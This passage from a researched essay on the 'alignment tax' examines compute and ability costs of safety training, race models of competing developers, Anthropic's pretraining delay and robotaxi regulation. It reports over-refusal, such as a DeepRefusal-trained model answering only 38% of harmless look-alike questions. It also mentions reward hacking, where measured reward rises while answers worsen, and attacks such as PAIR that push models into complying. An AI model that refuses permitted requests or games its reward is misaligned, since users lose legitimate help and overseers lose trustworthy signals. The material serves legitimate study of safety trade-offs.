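An example with two responses shows why. Suppose that A is worth 0.505 and B is worth 0.495, but the learner's estimates swap these values. Without a penalty, the learner always picks B and loses 0.01. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that picks each response half the time, the best policy picks A 52.5% of the time, and the mistaken learner picks it 47.5% of the time. The mistake then lowers the penalized objective by only 0.0005, a twentieth of the loss without the penalty.

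In general, an estimation error of $\delta$ can cause a loss of about $\delta$ without the penalty, but only about $\delta^2/\beta$ with it. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of ratings, so the squared error shrinks as one over the number of ratings. With the penalty, halving the loss therefore takes twice as many ratings instead of four times as many.

The saving is a factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$, so it shrinks as the penalty weakens. The table shows this for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constant factors.

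| Weight $\beta$ | Ratings without penalty | Ratings with penalty | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100× |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10× |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |

With the weight of 0.0001 that NVIDIA used, a learner would not save any ratings at this accuracy. The reference model must also produce varied enough responses for the ratings to be informative. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs at least $D^2/\beta^2$ ratings, where $D$ increases as this coverage gets worse. If $D^2 = 100$ and $\beta = 0.01$, it needs at least a million ratings, which eliminates the tenfold saving.

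But the two learners optimize different objectives. In the example, the best penalized policy still picks B 47.5% of the time, which loses nearly 0.005 of reward however much data the learner collects. Without the penalty, a learner with enough data picks A every time and loses no reward.

A short calculation shows how much of the saving depends on this change. If the reference model produces the best response with probability $q$, always giving that response incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/q)$. The best penalized policy therefore gives up at most that much reward. To guarantee that this is no more than $\varepsilon$, one needs

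$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

If the reference model gives the best response with a one-in-a-million chance, $\beta$ would have to be below $\varepsilon/13.8$. But the penalty saves ratings only if $\beta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, so both conditions can hold only if the reference model already gives the best response more than 37% of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees little to a developer who wants only the highest reward. The penalty does reduce the number of ratings needed by a developer who wants to stay near the reference model anyway, perhaps because the reward model is unreliable further away.

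### When the penalty pays for itself

The timings give the extra cost of each step, but the cost ratio also depends on how many steps each method needs to reach the same performance. If the penalty makes a step longer by a fraction $c$, the ratio in elapsed time is

$$\rho = (1+c)\,\frac{\text{steps with penalty}}{\text{steps without penalty}}.$$

At the 34% overhead per step that Niu and colleagues measured on Llama, the penalty has to cut the number of steps by about a quarter to break even, compared with about a tenth at the 11% in the invented example. None of the reports on reasoning models gives the number of steps needed to reach the same performance with and without the penalty, so the full ratio is unknown.

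The penalty is most likely to do more harm than good in mathematics and similar subjects, where a program can check the answers and, as DeepSeek found, learning can go better without it. It adds little time when other work takes up most of each training step, for example when an agent writes thousands of tokens and then waits for software tests to finish. It need not take much extra memory either, because a developer who trains only a small add-on to a frozen model (an *adapter*) can switch off the add-on to recover the reference model instead of storing a second copy.

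The penalty saves resources when it prevents failed runs. Suppose that a run without it fails with probability $p$ and has to be restarted. A success then takes $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, so a penalty that lengthens every run by 34% but prevents all failures saves resources on average once $p$ is above about 25%. The threshold is higher if developers can spot a failing run early. With a flawed reward model, an unpenalized run may not fail visibly, because its measured reward goes up while its answers get worse. Further training then doesn't produce the model that the developer wanted.

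Most of these savings come from steadier training, for which a tiny penalty weight and a moving reference are often enough. Keeping a model near behaviour that people have already checked requires a fixed reference and a weight large enough to hold it there. The 34% and 37% figures include the extra computation such a penalty requires, but not the slower learning or lower final performance it might cause.

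## The cost of safety training for language models

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. It is not strictly conservative learning, because its purpose is to change the model's behaviour, and often no rule limits how much the model may change. But most alignment taxes measured in language models come from safety training, because researchers can easily test a model's abilities before and after it. When safety training damages older skills, developers can add a conservative rule to protect them, and the extra resources this takes are attributable to conservative learning.

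### InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 first on answers written by people and then by reinforcement learning, using PPO and a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, training on the written answers took 4.9 (0.13% as much) and the reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%).

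Leike's rough guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost is three to twelve times the second percentage, because it covers the whole alignment effort as well as the computation. Leike added that most of this cost does not depend on the model's size. The same effort would be 0.5–2% of the development cost of a model ten times as expensive, although developers may well choose to spend more on aligning such a model.

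Early versions of InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues therefore mixed text from GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the declines on every benchmark, and the model outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but it still lagged on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, because it significantly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests.

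The 60 petaflop/s-days include this repair, and the published settings allow an estimate of its share. The team used eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 practice responses. If every example filled the model's context of about 2,048 tokens, then at $6N$ operations per token the repair took

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 256{,}000 \times 2{,}048) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{21}$$

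operations, or 51 petaflop/s-days. On this estimate, protecting the old skills raised the computation for reinforcement learning from about 9 petaflop/s-days to 60. That is nearly seven times as much for this stage, but the addition is only 1.4% of what GPT-3's pretraining took. It is also one of the few cases in which anyone can say roughly how much computation it took to win back most of a lost score.

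### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can do much more damage to models that reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it separately on two sets of 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, going through each set five times. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, a sample of the SafeChain dataset, contains long reasoning.

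The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME competition, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500, and the percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
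| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model safe but left it performing worse than before it learned to reason. With SafeChain, the model kept about two-thirds of what it had gained from learning to reason, but it still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

Safety training took only 10 minutes on eight GPUs with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain. A developer who counted only this computation would miss the model's loss of up to half its score and conclude that the alignment tax was negligible.

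Huang and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt their conclusion that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of training. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost ability without becoming safer, which suggests that the training data was unsuitable. On a third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the third model's own reasoning. Neither training set contained ordinary reasoning problems, so nothing in the procedure protected the models' reasoning ability the way the pretraining text had protected InstructGPT's older skills.

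### Removing the harmful part of an update

One way to protect older skills is to change the update itself. At each step, training computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the error on the safety examples. Moving in that direction may increase the error on other tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, therefore compute a second set of gradients on a few hundred general examples and subtract the overlap:

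$$\tilde{g} = g - UU^{\top}g,$$

where $g$ is the safety gradient and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that span the general gradients. A small step along $-\tilde{g}$ leaves the error on the general examples unchanged to a first approximation. Because the directions shift as the model changes, the method recomputes them regularly, for instance every 30 updates. NSPO follows a similar idea but protects the outputs of each layer.

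Sun and colleagues tested the method on two models with 10,000 safety examples. Unusually, they also reported what the protection cost. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | Time | Tokens | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Factual recall | Robustness to altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
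| Safety data only | 1 h 49 min | 4.0 million | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| With general data | 4 h 05 min | 25.2 million | 70.4 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 75.4 |
| With projection | 2 h 56 min | 4.4 million | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 69.7 |

Projection took 61% longer than plain safety training, although it used only 11% more tokens. It recovered about four-fifths of the model's loss in following instructions and all of its loss in factual recall, but almost none of its loss in robustness. It also lowered safety by three points. Mixing in general data, the remedy that had worked for InstructGPT, took more than twice as long as plain training and made the model much less safe and even worse at following instructions. The remedy therefore does not work everywhere, at least not with this mixture.

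The average reported for projection is less informative than these scores. Sun and colleagues average the percentage change on ten tests, and projection raises the average gain from safety training on Qwen from 33.9% to 39.1%. But the model answers so few of the factual questions correctly that going from 0.8% to 3.6% counts as a very large relative improvement. That test alone adds 8.5 percentage points to the average, more than the 5.2-point difference. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores. On the other model, Llama3.1-8B, projection recovered less than a third of the loss in following instructions.

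### Training on the model's own answers

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the loss to how safety training uses its examples. Ordinary supervised training teaches the model to reproduce a fixed answer word for word and gives every word equal weight, even though whether a model refuses depends mostly on how its answer begins.

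To show this, they took 500 answers that a small model had given to harmful requests. At each token, they compared the model's probabilities with those of an identical copy instructed to refuse. The probabilities differed most within the first 10 tokens, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here", which often open a compliant answer. They differed much less after about the thirtieth token. Most of a fixed example is therefore largely unrelated to the decision to refuse, and training the model to imitate all of it can disturb its reasoning.

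Their remedy works as follows.

1. The model answers a request in its own words.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones, assigns probabilities to each next token of that answer.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

Where the model and its copy already agree, the update is close to zero, so training mainly changes the model's predictions for the few tokens where they differ. The finished model does not need the instruction that the copy relies on.

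Fu and colleagues compared this with two kinds of supervised training on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One kind used answers from a larger model, and the other used stored answers from the model being trained. The table gives averages calculated from their scores. The safety score is 100 minus the average rate of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals on five tests.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Change in reasoning |
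|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 | – |
| Answers by a larger model | 74.5 | 63.8 | −4.5 |
| Stored answers by the same model | 85.7 | 64.8 | −3.5 |
| New answers during training | 89.7 | 67.9 | −0.4 |

The new method almost eliminated the average loss, and two of the five models reasoned better than before. This is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Each result comes from one random seed, and more than half of the method's reasoning advantage over training on stored answers comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Three of the five models were also less resistant to PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its request, than when trained on stored answers.

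The new method needs about 1.5 times as much computation as training on stored answers, if the answers are equally long. By the rule of thumb used for the KL penalty, writing an answer, checking it against the copy and training on it take $10N$ operations per token, so three passes through the data take $30N$. With stored answers, the model writes once and trains three times, which takes $20N$. The difference in elapsed time is probably larger, because writing text is slow.

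### Computation per safety update

Some safety methods take much more computation than others because they attack the model while training it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares methods by the number of forward and backward passes needed for each update. Training on ordinary examples of refusals needs one of each. Two methods that attack the model, CAT and LAT, need 11 of each because every update includes searching for a change to the model's internal signals that would make it comply with a harmful request.

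Coalson and Hong's method needs about two of each. It finds a direction in the model's internal signals that triggers refusal, blocks that direction, and trains the model to refuse without it. Repeating this gives the model several independent ways of refusing, so an attack that suppresses one leaves the others in place.

Passes per update are easy to compare across hardware, but they don't account for the number of updates. Coalson and Hong repeat their procedure up to ten times, training again each time. They found that six or seven rounds work nearly as well and that a quarter of the data keeps most of the benefit. They estimate that combining these changes with a more efficient way of updating the parameters would cut total computation by a factor of eight. Such savings can affect the total more than whether each update takes one pass or two.

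An update that takes little compute can also cause a larger loss of usefulness. On IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, a one-pass method called DeepRefusal cut the average success rate of attacks from 46% to 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for Coalson and Hong's method. But the model trained with DeepRefusal answered only 38% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, down from 94%, while the model trained with Coalson and Hong's method answered all of them. The two models had nearly the same general accuracy, at 66.2% and 66.7%, so a study that tested only general accuracy would have missed the loss that users would notice most.

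### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also start safety training during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, using roughly 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per model. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well.

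The model with the added documents behaved badly much less often. When asked to choose between two actions in such situations, it picked the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both models had gone through the same further training and received a prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 9% and 34%. But the test is simple, and models this small cannot carry out the complicated misbehaviour that worries researchers most.

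The extra training took little computation. Adding documents throughout pretraining takes about 200 GPU-hours, estimated in proportion to the number of tokens. Tice and colleagues also tried adding a short stage at the end, with half a billion tokens of the new documents and half a billion of older data, which takes about 36 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the total. In their comparison of the two timings, the finished models chose the bad action 13.2% of the time when the documents were added throughout and 15.2% when they were added only at the end.

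Producing the documents also takes computation, possibly more than training on them. Tice and colleagues generated theirs with several language models, some of which had 32 billion parameters. Writing a token with a model of that size takes 64 billion operations (at $2N$ per token), whereas training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on it takes 41 billion. But a developer can reuse the documents, so they don't have to be generated again for every model.

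Average performance on seven ability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents were included throughout training, and to 0.47 when they were included at the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance, and the true drop may be smaller or larger. Some scores fell by more than the average. With documents throughout, the score on an easy science test fell from 0.85 to 0.74. With documents at the end, the loss was mainly in general knowledge, which fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

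### When the lost ability is the purpose

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The company said the model became less skilled at hacking, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anybody run it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Once the weights are public, a company can no longer rely on filters around its own service to stop misuse.

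Moonshot wanted the model to be worse at hacking, so a lower score on a hacking test measures the benefit, even though a definition that counts every lost point would include it in the tax. The tax is the work of filtering the data plus any useful ability lost along with the hacking skill, perhaps in finding and repairing security flaws.

### What a comparable measurement would report

Most papers define the tax as a lost benchmark score. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or rises. Under that definition, a method that restores every lost point has no tax even if it triples the computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a loss in its definition, calling the tax a loss of general performance that safety training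 "inevitably" causes, but two of the five models in Fu and colleagues' experiment are counterexamples.

A measurement comparable with the cost ratios for robots would hold both ability and safety fixed. Let $C_{\text{free}}(p)$ be the computation needed to build an ordinary model with ability $p$, and $C_{\text{safe}}(p,s)$ the computation needed to build one with the same ability that also meets a safety standard $s$. The ratio to report is

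$$\rho(p,s) = \frac{C_{\text{safe}}(p,s)}{C_{\text{free}}(p)}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical model takes 10,000 GPU-hours to build and scores 60. Safety training takes 100 hours, meets the standard and lowers the score to 58. If doubling the pretraining adds 4 points, the developer could recover the missing 2 points with about 41% more pretraining, or 4,100 hours. But if mixing old data into the safety training recovers them with only 150 extra hours, the developer will do that instead, for a total of 250 hours and a tax of 2.5%. Because the tax depends on which repair takes the least compute, a study that reports only the 2-point loss doesn't show whether the tax is 2.5% or more than 40%.

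Computation for training is also only part of the alignment tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the training needed to correct a model's failures, but warns that this measure excludes the work of finding the failures and checking the corrections. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45–71% of the GPU time. At those shares, evaluation would add 205 to 612 hours to the 250 hours in the example, raising the tax to 4.5–8.6%.

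Time and money also need separate figures, because a slower training run can be cheaper. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lists both for its training runs on a commercial service. One run on a Llama model took about 12 hours and cost $17.34, while one on a Qwen model took about 30 hours and cost $1.73.

The choice of tests affects the result as much as the choice of resource. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, usefulness for the task and fit with people's preferences together. For a full report, developers would also measure refusals of harmless requests, which ordinary benchmarks miss, and state in advance which abilities they mean to remove. They would repeat the training often enough to distinguish a two-point loss from chance. This takes hours for small models, but each repeat takes another 20,000 GPU-hours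 for a model like those of Tice and colleagues.

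## Whether the cost drives competing developers away from safe methods

Suppose two companies sell equally capable language models, and one adopts a safe method that makes every answer 10% more expensive to produce. If the answers look the same to customers, who can switch easily, and no rule makes the rival adopt the method too, the first company has to accept lower profits, raise prices and lose customers, or give up the method.

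This argument assumes that developers know how large the alignment tax is, that buyers switch easily and that no rule binds every developer. The evidence on learning methods casts some doubt on the first assumption. Developers who dropped the KL penalty may not have known how much it was slowing them down, and anyone who relied on SPIBB's formula would greatly overestimate the data needed for safe improvement. Developers respond to the tax they expect, which may be very different from the actual tax.

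### Customers who can leave

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch suppliers. Many use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, and changing to another supplier's takes little work. A supplier that is 10% more expensive could therefore lose many customers in the long run. Leike added that a tax discourages safe methods even without competitors, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay means lost sales.

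Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and gained more users. Leike noted that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which would have attracted users whatever its safety measures.

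More recent figures show how quickly spending can shift between developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Little more than two weeks later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) put Astra at about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, weekly spending on OpenAI's models had just exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

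Large companies change suppliers more slowly, which is why some investors thought Astra was no great threat to Anthropic. The buyers who did move were also responding to a new model's abilities. Their behaviour makes it plausible that a developer with a large performance tax would lose customers quickly, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a 10% tax.

### A race to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a harsher competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's safety matters. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

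A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all face the same choice, so they settle on the same level of safety, at which no team would gain by cutting safety a little more. We can find that level by supposing that one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

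1. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, because either team's AI works with probability $s$ and the team values its own success $e$ more than the rival's.
3. Its own AI is now more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. Since it wins with probability $1/n$, this costs it $\varepsilon/n$.

The gain and the loss balance when $se/\mu = 1/n$, which gives

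$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that number is above 1. Two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu=1$ choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the runner-up can catch up by choosing $s-\Delta$, which gives it an AI that works with probability $s-\Delta$. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$ to the runner-up. The two options are equally good for it when $s = \Delta/e$, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With $e=1$, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3.

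Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three situations, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
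| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At $\mu=10$ and $e=1$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

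The last rows matter most for the alignment tax. Going from no safety to full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so $\mu$ is the range of capability measured in units of the tax. When $\mu$ is 1, full safety lowers the score by as much as the difference between the weakest and the strongest possible team. When $\mu$ is 100, it lowers the score by 1% of that difference, and the risk is at most 1%. Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore supports the fear that a large tax leads to reckless races, but it also implies that a small tax does little harm. They do not estimate $\mu$ for real developers.

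### When the size of the delay matters

In later race models, developers often choose between a safe method and a faster, unsafe one. In a simple version, two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 1, and the faster one always wins. The unsafe method destroys the prize with probability $p$. If both use the safe method, each can expect half the prize. A developer who switches to the unsafe method while the rival stays safe can expect $1-p$, which is more than half whenever $p$ is below 50%. The rival then does better by switching too, and each can expect $(1-p)/2$, which is less than if both had used the safe method.

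In this version of the model, a developer who finishes a day late loses as surely as one who finishes a year late, so it in effect treats any tax as decisive.

A small change makes the size of the tax count. (This is an original calculation.) Suppose luck and skill would put one developer ahead by anything up to $G$ months, with every margin in either direction equally likely, and the safe method adds a delay of $d$ months, with $d$ no larger than $G$. Dropping it while the rival keeps it raises the chance of winning from $1/2$ to $1/2 + d/(2G)$. This pays only if

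$$p < \frac{d}{G+d}.$$

With $G=3$ months, a developer who would save three months by dropping the safe method does so if they put the chance of disaster below 50%, while one who would save only three days does so if they put it below about 3%. When the tax is small, then, only developers who think the unsafe method is nearly safe have reason to use it. Those who underestimate the danger may still drop a safe method that delays them very little.

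Both calculations assume that the first developer to finish wins. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition over completion dates from competition over cost and performance. If one AI system could improve itself very fast and give its owner a decisive advantage, a project that took 100 days longer would lose even if its system were twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead spread gradually through the economy, 100 days would hardly matter, and the systems with the best combination of cost and performance would win.

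Different conservative rules would put a developer at a disadvantage in different kinds of competition. A performance floor like Zonlex's mostly delays learning, which matters when developers are racing to meet a date. Conformal policy control can double the computation for every action for as long as a system runs, which matters when they compete on cost. A safety limit that rules out the best policies lowers performance no matter how long the developer waits.

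### Turning extra compute into delay

Most measured taxes are in compute, so comparing them with a competitor's lead requires an exchange rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a safe method multiplies the cost by $\rho$, its user can reach the score at the old price after waiting

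$$12 \times \frac{\ln \rho}{\ln 13} \text{ months}.$$

The next table applies this to several taxes. The last column uses the condition from the two-developer race, with margins of up to three months.

| Cost ratio $\rho$ | Example | Equivalent delay | Dropping the method pays if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | Highest estimate for a KL penalty's reference pass, relative to pretraining | 3 days | 3% |
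| 1.1 | Leike's possibly prohibitive tax | 2 weeks | 13% |
| 1.3 | Best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks | 5 weeks | 29% |
| 2 | Best-of-2 on every task | 3.2 months | 50% |
| 100 | Worst case for a strict safety limit with a margin of 10 | 22 months | 50% |

These delays are only illustrative, because Epoch's figure tracks the price of getting a given score from whichever models are available, and the price of training a new model may fall at a different rate. The rate also varies between tests. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Epoch found that the cost per question fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a drop of more than 80-fold a year. At that rate, prices fall enough in about eight days to offset a 10% tax.

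A constant tax also causes only a constant delay if costs fall equally fast for everyone. A company with a cost ratio of 1.1 stays two weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, or it can pay 10% more to avoid the delay. Whether that is bearable depends on Kokotajlo's distinction. Two weeks may be a small part of a company's technical lead, but customers who compare prices notice a 10% difference immediately.

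### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted a delay that no law required. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

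Both measures are time taxes of the kind Leike described, but they are not conservative learning, since neither limits how far the model's behaviour may change in training. They show how much delay one leading company was willing to accept. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

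Forecasters think the delay will matter much less than that comparison suggests. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that other research continues during the delay, and adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

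The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly automated AI research, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on models from the AI Futures Project, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

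If the forecasts are right, Anthropic gained six weeks for security and alignment work and lost a few days of progress. That is encouraging for anyone who wants other companies to do the same, but because the loss was small, it is weak evidence that a company would accept a large alignment tax. The forecasts also leave out sales, and releasing a product six weeks late may lose more revenue than the two or three days of lost research would suggest.

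Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably reveal it if the delay were fake. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day promise was genuine but hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

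The company's market position also makes its motives hard to judge. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead without losing it, so the leader would be expected to show some caution even if competition pushes every other developer towards danger.

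Within a week of Amodei's call for a slower pace that September, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter GPT-6 Astra, according to three anonymous sources cited by The Straits Times. One of the people involved said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Driverless cars

Regulators can take driverless cars off the road, so a company that skips safety work can lose its market. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety (Price, 2026, *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

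Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Only two of the five, Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area, are in California, so Waymo also gave up freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without an order from those states. It may have acted out of its own caution or to avoid similar orders elsewhere.

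Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A good safety record and a large business can go together, but this doesn't show that the record produced the business. The good average also didn't prevent a ban over a particular kind of failure.

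Cruise, once Waymo's main American rival, lost far more. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged them about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. Cruise soon halted driverless rides everywhere. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

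Differences in caution may not fully explain why Cruise closed and Waymo survived. General Motors attributed the closure to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and the accident began with another driver's mistake. The companies also differed in their technology and their owners. The two cases show that a regulator can make unsafe operation expensive when failures happen in public and people can trace them to one company. But a flaw in a language model may go unnoticed for months, and a court or regulator may be unable to tell which company's model caused the harm.

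### Safe methods that pay for themselves

Developers have no reason to avoid a safe method that makes money. Some writers on AI safety call this an *alignment windfall*, in contrast to an alignment tax. Training on human feedback is the standard example. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to ordinary models of similar size, and that they probably would have preferred it even to ordinary models that used much more compute per answer.

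Conservative learning can produce windfalls too. The cautious robot in the invented example finished 10% sooner because it spent less time being picked up, and SPIBB produced better policies than ordinary learning did from the same records. A company in either situation would want the conservative method even if it cared only about profit.

Windfalls are limited to the kinds of safety that customers want for themselves. A business that uses a model to write software will pay for one that follows instructions and does not delete files. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help somebody else attack a power station. Companies also have to know that a windfall exists. Whoever discovers one has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and a developer may never try a method that has a reputation for being expensive.

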